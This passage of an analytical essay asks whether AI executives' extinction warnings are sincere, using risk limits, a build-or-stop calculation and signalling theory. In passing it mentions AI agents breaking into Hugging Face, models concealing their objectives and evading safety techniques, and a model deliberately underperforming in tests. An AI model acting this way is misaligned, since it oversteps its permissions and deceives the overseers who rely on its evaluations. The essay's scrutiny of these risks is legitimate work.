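Anthropic only partly fits the bootlegger's role. Yandle's bootleggers usually stay out of sight, while Amodei gives many of the warnings himself. Yandle did describe bootleggers "in Baptist costumes", such as the corn growers who wanted to save an ethanol subsidy and marked Earth Day 1998 by praising ethanol's effect on global warming. But Amodei was worried about AI long before he had a company, so he may be a sincere Baptist who now also profits from regulation.

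Some of the most committed campaigners on extinction risk no longer assume that Anthropic is acting in good faith. The day before its shares began trading, Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks, Nate Soares and others signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. This account comes from Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to both the signatories and Anthropic. All three men lead organizations that warn about AI catastrophe, so they presumably believe the danger is real and object to Anthropic using it for its own ends, as Yandle's Baptists might have objected to the bootleggers.

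### Attention drawn from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah that "the real danger is not in the future". She meant that AI is already eliminating jobs, expanding surveillance and concentrating power. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from present dangers. She pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people.

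Warnings of catastrophe would benefit a company by taking up the limited time that the public and lawmakers have. Hearings on superintelligence leave less time for questions about data centers or copyright, which could lead to lawsuits and rules that cost the company money now. Luccioni and LaCroix add that talk of "rogue" AI shifts blame from companies to their models. They argue that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, people discussed the models' unpredictable behavior when they should have been asking about OpenAI's poor security.

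The complaint dates back at least to the 2023 statement on extinction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called that statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Hendrycks, whose center had published the statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

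If talk of extinction distracts people from the present harms of AI, attention to those harms should fall, or grow more slowly, as such talk increases. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers whether anything like this has happened. It breaks the critics' argument into two steps. First, talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. Second, these effects supposedly distract people from present harms. For each effect, the paper considers whether it has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

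They found the causal link weak throughout. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the release of ChatGPT explained this better than the warnings did, because it excited investors and worried other people at the same time. Executives had power and money before they talked about extinction, and those in tobacco and energy had usually played risks down. Google responded publicly in 2024 when its image generator produced biased and inaccurate pictures, so at least one company was also talking about present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings had distracted him from present harms.

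Swoboda and colleagues also argued that attention to one danger need not take away from attention to another, though they allowed that some distraction was possible. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little to prevent an uncontrollable future system, so work on bias and work on control can compete for resources.

The paper rebuts the general claim that the warnings distract people better than it rebuts the accusation that executives intend them to, since an executive could try to distract people by talking about extinction and fail. It also shows that other explanations are plausible, but it doesn't measure how much the warnings shifted public attention, which would take experiments on real audiences. Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has a stake in the answer too.

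Events in 2026 mostly support those who doubt that extinction warnings distract the public from AI's use of electricity and water. The loudest warnings so far came in September. Two months later, in the midterm elections, American voters "resoundingly rejected AI data centers," according to The New Republic, and elected Democrats who are expected to slow construction. Even Luccioni and LaCroix, who believe the distraction is real, describe opposition to data centers as one of the most bipartisan issues of the campaign. Voters might have paid even more attention to electricity and water without the talk of extinction, but if the companies hoped it would make people forget these issues, it did not work.

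### A cautious image before a share sale or an election

Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, thinks the companies are answering a public backlash. He told Daily Sabah that their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". An unpopular company may face stricter laws and have trouble getting permission to build data centers, and both would worry investors. By calling for caution, it can present itself as the responsible firm in a frightening industry and propose the terms of its own supervision before anyone else does. The ABC News report found the companies doing this in September, when OpenAI was arguing for independent auditors in case the government refused to regulate.

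Marcus and Sacks accuse the companies of nearly opposite things. Sacks thinks Anthropic is frightening people into supporting regulation that it wants, while Marcus doubts that the companies intend to slow down at all.

If Marcus is right, calls for caution should cluster before important financial and political dates, require little of the company, and fade afterwards. The timing in 2026 looks suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers for share sales, and within days both proposed international arrangements to slow AI development. Anthropic's proposal for a temporary halt applied only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon, so a company could make such an offer and look cautious without having to stop.

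Both companies have an answer on timing. Since 2023, OpenAI has been calling for an international authority with power over the growth of AI, and an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had wanted regulation for several years. AI companies also raise money so often that almost any warning will fall close to a funding round. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is more than a change of image.

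The companies' statements once they no longer need the money would be better evidence. Around the time Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei was still warning that people could use AI to make biological weapons, according to Channel 4 News. That counts slightly against Marcus's argument, but a few days is too short to show whether the warnings will fade.

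## The case that anyone who believes the warnings should stop building

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky judge the executives by the odds of catastrophe the executives themselves give, so they don't need an account of what the executives want, as critics who accuse the companies of hype or lobbying do. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an end to the development of superintelligence. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the book in a talk at Harvard (The Tech, 2026). Some campaign groups also want development to end. Max Winga of ControlAI called for someone to "stop the mad race to build superintelligence" in CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*.

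The case against the executives has two premises and a conclusion:

1. You believe that your work carries a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on everyone.
3. So you must stop.

In 2023, Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and added that this left a 75% to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Soares and Yudkowsky call this a radical case of scope neglect, reacting to a vast harm much as one would to a small one. They think the chance of catastrophe is probably far above 50%, but their argument only requires that the speaker stand by his own estimate.

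Soares and Yudkowsky aren't sure that every executive who gives these warnings believes them. They suspect that some accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting their own friends and families to die. Their main example is Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and great companies. They say it has what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", because Altman expressed no grief, horror or urge to prevent what he was predicting. But Altman was probably half joking, and a surgeon can speak calmly about an operation she expects to fail, so tone is weak evidence of disbelief. The doubt also doesn't help the executives much, because they still have to answer the argument for stopping unless they have misled the public about how likely they think catastrophe is.

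### Risk limits for bridges, reactors and aircraft

The second premise means that a 10% to 25% risk is far too much to impose. It can't mean that nobody may impose any risk, because everyone who drives a car does that. Soares and Yudkowsky compare the range with the standard for bridges. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. The bottom of Amodei's range is 10,000 times higher. Soares and Yudkowsky write that governments would immediately close a bridge if engineers forecast a 10% chance that it would kill even one person.

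Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because its regulators had to decide how much risk of a large accident the public should bear. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (NRC, 2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that in 1976 a committee of the commission's advisers proposed an interim limit of one in a million per reactor per year for a serious accident, which it defined as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In 1980 the committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for large-scale melting of the fuel. Commission staff were still proposing that figure for damage to a reactor's core in the 1990s (NRC, 1997). For a large release of radioactive material, the commission had suggested studying a guideline of one in a million (NRC, 1998).

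These limits apply to one reactor for one year, so the risk adds up across reactors and years. A hundred reactors that each just met the 1-in-10,000 goal would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one fuel melt in ten years. That is close to Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. But a fuel melt may kill nobody, because reactors have containment buildings to keep the radiation in. For an accident as bad as an airliner crash, the 1976 limit would give the same hundred reactors a 0.1% chance per decade. Hubinger's estimate is more than 100 times higher, and it is for an outcome that would kill eight billion people.

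Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. Specifying the next generation is fair to Hubinger, who thinks the risk from present models is low. But nobody can opt out of living in a world with superintelligence the way a passenger can decline to board the new plane.

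An executive could object that engineers calculate their limits from measurements and long experience, whereas his 10% is a guess that mostly reflects uncertainty. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that a guess could as easily be too low as too high, and that being unable to make a better estimate is another reason to worry. They are right that the uncertainty isn't reassuring, because a guess of 10% would have to be 10,000 times too high for a company to meet the bridge standard.

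They also suggest why people inside the companies might not find the figures shocking. From the 1950s, deaths under anesthesia stayed between 1 and 10 per 10,000 patients for more than two decades, which anesthesiologists thought low compared with the rate of surgical complications. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and reduced the rate about a hundredfold. AI researchers who share double-digit estimates with their colleagues may have become used to danger in the same way, although they lack the record of deaths that anesthesiologists could learn from.

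### Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have faced a possible risk to everyone at least once before. In 1942, early in the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, and if that energy caused more fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders.

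In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the physicists' estimate came out slightly lower. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) gives the figure as one in three million, but two other accounts give three in a million. According to Buck, Compton also thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If so, he did not think a race against a dangerous rival justified taking a larger chance. Amodei's range is 33,000 to 83,000 times Compton's reported limit.

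The number may have little basis. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced it. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theorists, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) also raises doubts about the interview, because many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir nearly word for word. Kent still thinks Compton probably held the view, since as far as he knows Compton never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's lives.

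Bethe denied that there had ever been any odds to calculate, calling ignition "simply impossible". Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that a fire can spread through the air only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. Teller and two colleagues concluded in a 1946 report that the losses were always greater. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly rule ignition out. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller had assumed.

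AI developers have no such calculation. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the 1946 report with the one OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 in 2023. Teller and his colleagues ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research, and then released the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because they had a physical argument that ignition couldn't happen, while OpenAI relied on tests of what one model had managed to do.

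Kent argues for limits far stricter than Compton's. He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, which some people feared might create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. He calculated that the chance of a global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with official policy on radiation, even without counting future generations. One group of physicists had at first written that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent criticized it. The episode shows how casually people can set a limit for an experiment they want to see go ahead, although the figure wasn't an estimate of the risk and the physicists thought theory ruled the disaster out. Kent wanted limits agreed well in advance by a group that included experts with no stake in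 the experiment.

### The companies' reply as a calculation

Executives who keep building can accept all of these comparisons and still deny that they should stop. They reply that other companies would go on without them and take less care. A short calculation shows what would follow if that were true.

Let *A* be the counterfactual risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if the company abstains. Let *m* be the risk that its safety work removes, and *s* the risk that it adds by speeding up the race, for instance by pushing its rivals to hurry. All three are in percentage points. Then:

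Risk if the company builds = *A* − *m* + *s*

This is lower than *A* only if *m* is greater than *s*, so on risk alone, a company can justify building only if its safety work removes more danger than its participation adds.

Suppose *A* is 27, *m* is 4 and *s* is 2. If the company builds, the risk is 27 − 4 + 2, or 25%, two points lower than if it stops. Its chief executive could tell the public that there is a 25% chance of catastrophe and still be right to carry on. Now suppose the company does equally good safety work but its products alarm its rivals more, so that *s* is 6. The risk becomes 27 − 4 + 6, or 29%, two points higher than if it stops, so on risk alone the company should stop.

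If *m* stays at 4 and *s* at 6, but *A* is 23, the risk if the company builds is again 25%, but this time it would have been lower without the company. Two chief executives could therefore announce the same figure when one was making the world safer and the other was making it more dangerous. Someone who heard only the totals, and judged 25% acceptable and 29% not, would miss that difference.

So the argument from the stated odds doesn't work as it stands. Amodei's range is an estimate for AI as a whole, but the first premise treats it as the risk from one company's work. An executive can believe there is a 25% chance of catastrophe without believing that he is causing it.

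But he has to be right about *m* and *s*, and nobody knows how to measure either. If the catastrophe kills everyone, two percentage points of risk amount to 160 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. In the first example, an executive who overestimated *m* by three points would raise the risk while sincerely believing he was reducing it. He would also have a strong incentive to overestimate it, because a high value of *m* lets him keep his company.

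*m* is also easy to overestimate. A company could do some of its safety work without building frontier models, and that work can't justify building them. Suppose three of the four points in the first example came from such research. If the company stopped building but kept doing the research, the risk would be 24%, lower than the 25% if it keeps building.

The calculation has another weakness when several companies use it at once. Häggström compares the reasoning that "someone else will" build, combined with the companies' commercial incentives, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Every company faces a high value of *A* because the others are building. Each may find that its own *m* exceeds its *s*, yet together they may create far more risk than if all of them stopped. Häggström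 thinks this helps explain why the companies continue, but stresses that it does not automatically excuse them.

### What a stated probability commits a speaker to

An executive who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and relies on this reply doesn't have to stop at once, but he should at least tell the public what he thinks *m* and *s* are and defend those estimates. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, has asked for something similar. PC Gamer reported him as saying that companies should calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence, and that it isn't enough for them to say they "feel good about it". But his constant would be a single total, and the examples above show that readers can't tell from a total whether a company is helping. The company would also have to publish its estimate of the risk if it closed. Kent's advice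 about outside experts matters more here than it did for the collider, because a company's survival may depend on the answer.

He should also say in advance what would make him stop. If building is right only while *m* exceeds *s*, there must be evidence that would show it no longer does. A company might find, for example, that rivals had shortened their safety testing to keep up with its releases, or that its researchers could not solve a problem they had expected to solve before training a more capable model. According to NRC, the nuclear advisers proposed two numbers for each risk, a lower one for operators to aim at and an upper one that no plant could exceed. An AI company could likewise name a level of danger at which it would stop building, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

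Häggström doubts that the companies' present tests could show when they had reached such a level. No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet after its release. A capable model might also deliberately perform badly during testing, and testers could be exposed to a dangerous model before learning that it was dangerous. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, rather than wait for somebody else to show that it is large. Stopping conditions can still be useful, but his objection means that a company shouldn't treat a passed test as proof that it may continue.

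Above all, the executive should support a joint halt if he thinks it would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose an agreement among all developers would lower it from 25% to 5%, a drop of 20 points, compared with the two points the company achieved by building in the first example. Even a campaign with only a one-in-five chance of producing that agreement would lower the risk by four points on average, twice as much as building does. He could campaign while he builds, so supporting a halt doesn't require him to stop alone. He could also reasonably insist on inspections, because the risk would not fall to 5% if his rivals ignored the agreement.

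Soares himself proposes a joint halt of this kind. On the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he called for the United States, China and other countries to band together to stop superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky are suspicious of AI researchers who say that China will build it if they don't. They argue that anyone who sincerely expected disaster whichever country built it would at least bring up a treaty. Altman and Amodei have both now called for international arrangements to slow AI down, so this complaint applies more to some of their colleagues than to them.

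Coxon asked less of individual researchers. He urged them to demand different conditions rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass. That is a fair criticism of a public campaign, but a researcher who wanted to act on Coxon's appeal could still start by asking their employer for its estimates of *m* and *s* and the point at which it would stop.

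### Whether a lower total gives a company permission

Some critics would object even if a company could prove that *m* exceeded *s*. Häggström opens his paper with a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passengers refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asked, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

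If people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives, a company can't simply offset the risk it adds with the risk it removes. A doctor who has saved ten patients may not then endanger an eleventh without consent. In the first example above, the company's safety work removed four percentage points of risk and its racing added two. Those two points are a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe, or 2,000 times the standard for bridges, and on this view the company is responsible for them however good its safety work is.

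A strict right of this kind would forbid too much. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything weaker than a veto doesn't deserve to be called informed consent. Häggström instead proposes that companies should need democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

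The objection is weakest when people will face the danger whatever the company does. Imagine that a man who has had eight drinks is about to drive a bus, and a man who has had four takes the wheel from him. If the passengers can't get off and nobody else can drive, they may well be glad of the change. But they could still blame the second man if he could have taken the keys and chose to drive instead. Similarly, an AI company's claim to be reducing the danger is much less convincing if the company could help stop the race and doesn't try.

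### Whether the benefits could justify the risk

The calculation also leaves out the good that AI might do. An executive could admit that his company adds some risk and argue that cures for diseases, or protection against other disasters, justify it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar argument in 2023, which Häggström discusses. Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. He reasoned that AI might save people from the many other things that threaten to wipe them out. The logic is sound to a point, since someone who expected AI to reduce the other risks of extinction by three percentage points could accept two points of risk from AI and still face less risk overall.

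Executives can't dismiss the comparison with nuclear power by pointing to AI's benefits, because nuclear regulators took benefits into account too. The advisers who proposed the 1980 goals knew that people needed electricity. According to the NRC, they set the limits on risk to a plant's nearest neighbors below the corresponding risk from nuclear power's main competitor, and they used coal to judge how many cancer deaths were acceptable. They also suggested a ceiling of $5 million on what operators should spend to prevent one early death. Even after these allowances for cost and usefulness, their limits were many thousands of times lower than the odds that AI executives give.

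Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases. The risks may not be independent, since a method that keeps one model under control may work for the next. But a company that justifies each release separately could still expose people to a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

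A halt might also delay the benefits without losing them. Soares and Yudkowsky think it would be a tragedy if people never built smarter-than-human AI, but they object to building it before anyone knows how to control it. During a delay, people would die of diseases that an earlier AI might have cured. An executive who relies on the benefits therefore has to argue that these deaths, and any other disasters AI would have prevented in the meantime, outweigh the reduction in risk from the extra time. Aaronson's limit would not justify Amodei's building AI anyway, because the lowest chance of catastrophe Amodei gave is five times as high, though Amodei was also counting catastrophes that most people might survive.

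## Whether a self-interested motive makes a warning less candid

Soares and Yudkowsky hold the executives to their own estimates. Many other critics dismiss the estimates, because the people who give them stand to make a fortune from AI. This objection runs together four questions:

1. Is the warning true?
2. Does the speaker believe it?
3. Why did the speaker give it?
4. Did the speaker leave out anything the audience needed to know?

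A self-interested motive makes a warning less candid only if it leads the speaker to slant or withhold something, because candor depends on what he believes and what he leaves out. An executive who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is candid if he believes it and tells his audience everything it needs to know, even if he says it for the money and his estimate is wrong. If he made up the number to impress investors, he isn't being candid, even if it happens to be right.

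### Sincerity, accuracy and misleading truths

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), divided truthfulness into two virtues: Accuracy, the care a person takes to form true beliefs, and Sincerity, the disposition to say what one believes. Pocius (2020) points out in *Truthfulness* that a sincere speaker whose belief is false passes on a false belief. When Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, he was vouching for their sincerity, which leaves open whether they are right.

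Self-interest can make a speaker less accurate without making him insincere. For example, an executive may sincerely overestimate how much danger his safety work removes, because a high estimate gives him a reason to keep running his company.

A speaker can also mislead people without saying anything false. In one of Williams's examples, a woman tells a friend, "Someone has been opening your mail." The friend takes her to mean somebody else, but she opened it herself. Aquinas and Kant thought lying was worse in kind than misleading people this way. Williams disagreed, because listeners rely on what a speaker implies as well as on what she asserts. He would call the woman insincere. If sincerity only means saying what one believes, she is sincere but not candid. An AI executive would mislead people in the same way if he warned that "some companies" were cutting corners on safety, knowing that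 his own was one of them.

Coxon claims that executives soften their language for the press. They might defend this with Pocius's argument that a speaker may sometimes hide a belief to help a listener reach the truth. A psychoanalyst might correctly trace a patient's guilt to anger at his father, but keep quiet early in the treatment because the patient would reject the idea. An executive could likewise say that people stop listening when they hear "extinction". But voters can't wait as the patient can, because they need the executive's real estimate while they can still influence the laws on AI. The executive may also profit from the delay, which is a good reason to doubt that he softens his language for the voters' sake.

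### Kant's shopkeeper

Kant discussed an honest shopkeeper in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The philosopher Velleman describes two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one to attract customers and the other, who would prefer to cheat, solely because cheating is forbidden. Kant thought only the second man's act had moral worth.

Customers get the correct change whether a shopkeeper is honest on principle or because it is good for business. Likewise, if a warning about extinction is true and complete, the public learns just as much from it even if the executive gave it to raise his share price. Inferring that a claim is false from the speaker's motive is a version of the genetic fallacy. An umbrella seller profits from saying that it will rain, but he may still be right. Williams described the temptation to reason this way in "Why Philosophy Needs History", in the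 London Review of Books, where he called people "pervasively suspicious" and eager to see through appearances to the real motives behind them.

Motive still matters to people who can't check what they hear. A shopkeeper who is honest only for the sake of trade could cheat a small child without losing business, so the child has to rely on the shopkeeper's character in a way that a customer who counts his change does not. Most of the public is in the child's position on the question of extinction, because they cannot examine unreleased models or listen to private conversations at Anthropic and so depend partly on what insiders tell them. Williams thought this kind of reliance needs speakers who value sincerity for itself, since others may stop telling the truth when it no longer benefits them.

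Most people have mixed motives. The shopkeeper may want more customers and also hate cheating, so it helps to ask what he would do if honesty cost him money. For Amodei, we have a partial answer because he was discussing the danger years before he had a company, but that doesn't explain the timing of his later warnings.

### A surgeon, a car dealer and a chief executive

Suppose a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation tells a patient that 2 in 100 people die from it. The warning might lose her the fee, but it might also bring her more patients by making her seem careful, or protect her from a lawsuit. None of this makes the warning less candid. She would be less than candid if she failed to mention that physiotherapy works nearly as well, or that her own patients die at twice that rate. Her fee is a reason to ask about those omissions in particular. An AI executive who gives the overall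 risk of catastrophe, but not what he thinks the risk would be if his company stopped, makes the same kind of omission as a surgeon who doesn't mention physiotherapy.

A car dealer who discloses a true risk only when it helps sales is not being candid, even if he believes what he says. Suppose he knows that a cheap hatchback has weak brakes. He warns the customers who could afford a larger car and says nothing to the rest, who are the most likely to buy the hatchback. Even the customers he warns can't treat his silence about other faults as a sign that there are none. An AI company would resemble him if it talked about extinction when it wanted investment and dropped the subject when lawmakers proposed limits on its own models. To detect this, someone would have to compare what the company told different audiences at different times.

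The remaining case is an executive who warns the public but reassures investors. In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would describe the risk of catastrophe to shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus, when it appeared, did include warnings. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization". It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

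Zvi still found the document less frank than Anthropic's public statements. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only in the passive voice, which lets a writer describe a disaster without naming who would cause it. But Anthropic does name its own models as a possible source of harm in passages that Nolan quotes, so the complaint doesn't apply to the whole document. Zvi also thought Anthropic understated how much it would give up for safety. He describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

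Some difference in tone between the prospectus and the interviews is reasonable. Williams noted that British ministers may not lie to Parliament but may answer selectively, and he saw some sense in the convention because their opponents know the rules and can press them. Investors and their advisers also know how lawyers write a prospectus, while people watching an interview have less reason to be on guard. But Anthropic would have misled one audience if someone who read only the prospectus came away with a very different idea of the danger from someone who heard only Amodei's interviews. Zvi's reading suggests there is such a difference, though he is only one reader and already knew the interviews.

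### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the audience can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much an audience can learn from such a message when its interests differ from the speaker's.

Suppose an executive knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100. The public thinks every level is equally likely and wants to react in proportion to the danger. If the executive wants the same reaction, he can state the number and the public can believe him. But suppose he wants them to react as though the danger were 10 points higher than it is, perhaps because alarm brings in investment. If they took his numbers literally, he would say 50 when the truth was 40. They would learn to discount what he said, and he would then exaggerate more.

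In this example he can credibly tell the public only whether the danger is below or above 30. The public reacts to "low" as it would to a danger of 15, the middle of the lower range, and to "high" as it would to 65, the middle of the upper range. When the danger is exactly 30, he wants a reaction of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 he does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high", so he has no reason to lie. If his bias grows to 25 points or more, the public can learn nothing from him.

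A speaker who wants more or less alarm than the danger deserves can still be informative, but people should trust his broad claims more than his exact ones. His claim that catastrophe is a real possibility may still be credible even if his bias makes the difference between 20% and 25% meaningless. However, this reasoning assumes that the public knows the size and direction of the bias, and critics of the AI companies can't agree on either.

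Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can be more convincing than talk. In his example, employers can't tell workers who produce 1 unit from workers who produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worth it for a more productive worker, who spends 0.75, but not for a less productive one, who would spend 1.5. Employers can then tell them apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing.

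The signal works because it costs one kind of worker more than the other. An expensive video about the dangers of AI wouldn't work as a signal, since it costs an executive the same whether or not he believes it. A long delay in releasing a model would work better, because an executive who thinks the model is dangerous expects some protection in return for the lost sales, while one who thinks it is safe does not.

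Anthropic may have given up very little by talking about extinction. The State of AI, a website, argued before the prospectus appeared that the subject had been "unusually cheap" for the company to discuss, because it set Anthropic apart from its rivals. We have to look at the companies' conduct to see what they have actually given up.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

Courts face a similar problem with hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, because cross-examination is a better way to test what he said.

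The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in the trunk of a car Reginald Harris was driving. He admitted knowing about the drugs but said he was transporting them for Fredel Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only those parts of a statement that themselves hurt the speaker. Harris's admission did not make the rest of his story more reliable, and he may have hoped that blaming Williamson would earn him a lighter sentence.

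Anthropic's prospectus also mixes admissions with claims that help the company. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company suggests that it is best placed to deal with the risk. Mint reports that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the danger. By the Court's reasoning, believing the admission of danger gives no extra reason to believe either claim.

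The admission also may not hurt Anthropic at all. A statement that advanced AI could kill everyone applies equally to its rivals, and critics have proposed several ways the company might profit from it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is more likely to hurt the company, because its reputation rests on safety. That makes it better evidence that he means what he says than his 10% estimate, which investors could take as a sign that the technology is powerful.

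### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Imagine 200 executives, 100 of whom believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. Before any of them speaks, an observer would put the chance that a given executive believes this at 50%. Suppose 60 of the believers and 30 of the non-believers warn the public. Of the 90 who warn, 60 are believers, so a warning raises the chance to 67%. If only 5 non-believers warn, 60 of the 65 who warn are believers, and the chance rises to 92%.

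| Believers who warn | Non-believers who warn | Chance of belief after a warning | Chance of belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

The dispute about sincerity is thus largely about whether people who don't believe the warnings would have reason to give them. Alexander thinks few would, because frightening the public would be a terrible business strategy, while critics who regard the warnings as advertising think many would, because it is easy and profitable.

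If non-believers warn of catastrophe as often as believers do, an observer who starts out 50% confident that a speaker believes the warning stays at 50% after hearing it. To treat the warning as a sign of disbelief, a critic has to show that non-believers warn more often than believers. That could happen if companies silenced their worried employees and let the sales staff give the warnings, but a profit motive alone isn't enough to show this.

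A prospectus probably belongs near the top of the table. Investors can sue a company that omits an important risk from its prospectus, so lawyers would want the warning there whatever the directors believed. If 90% of directors who believed the warning included it, and 80% of those who didn't believe it did too, then seeing the warning would raise a 50% estimate that the directors believed it to only 53%.

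The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone might already put the chance that Amodei believes his warnings at 90% because of what he said before he had a company. The warnings would then raise that estimate to 95%, even if non-believers warned 30% of the time. All these figures are about belief, so an observer who is 95% sure that Amodei is sincere still has to decide whether he is right.

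Repeated warnings are weaker evidence that an executive believes them than they seem. If each were independent and believers were twice as likely as non-believers to give it, five warnings would raise the chance that he believes them from 50% to 97%. But an executive who had chosen fear as a sales strategy would give all five, so together they may be little more evidence than the first alone. A sixth would add more if he gave it when silence would have served him better.

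## What the companies' conduct shows about their warnings

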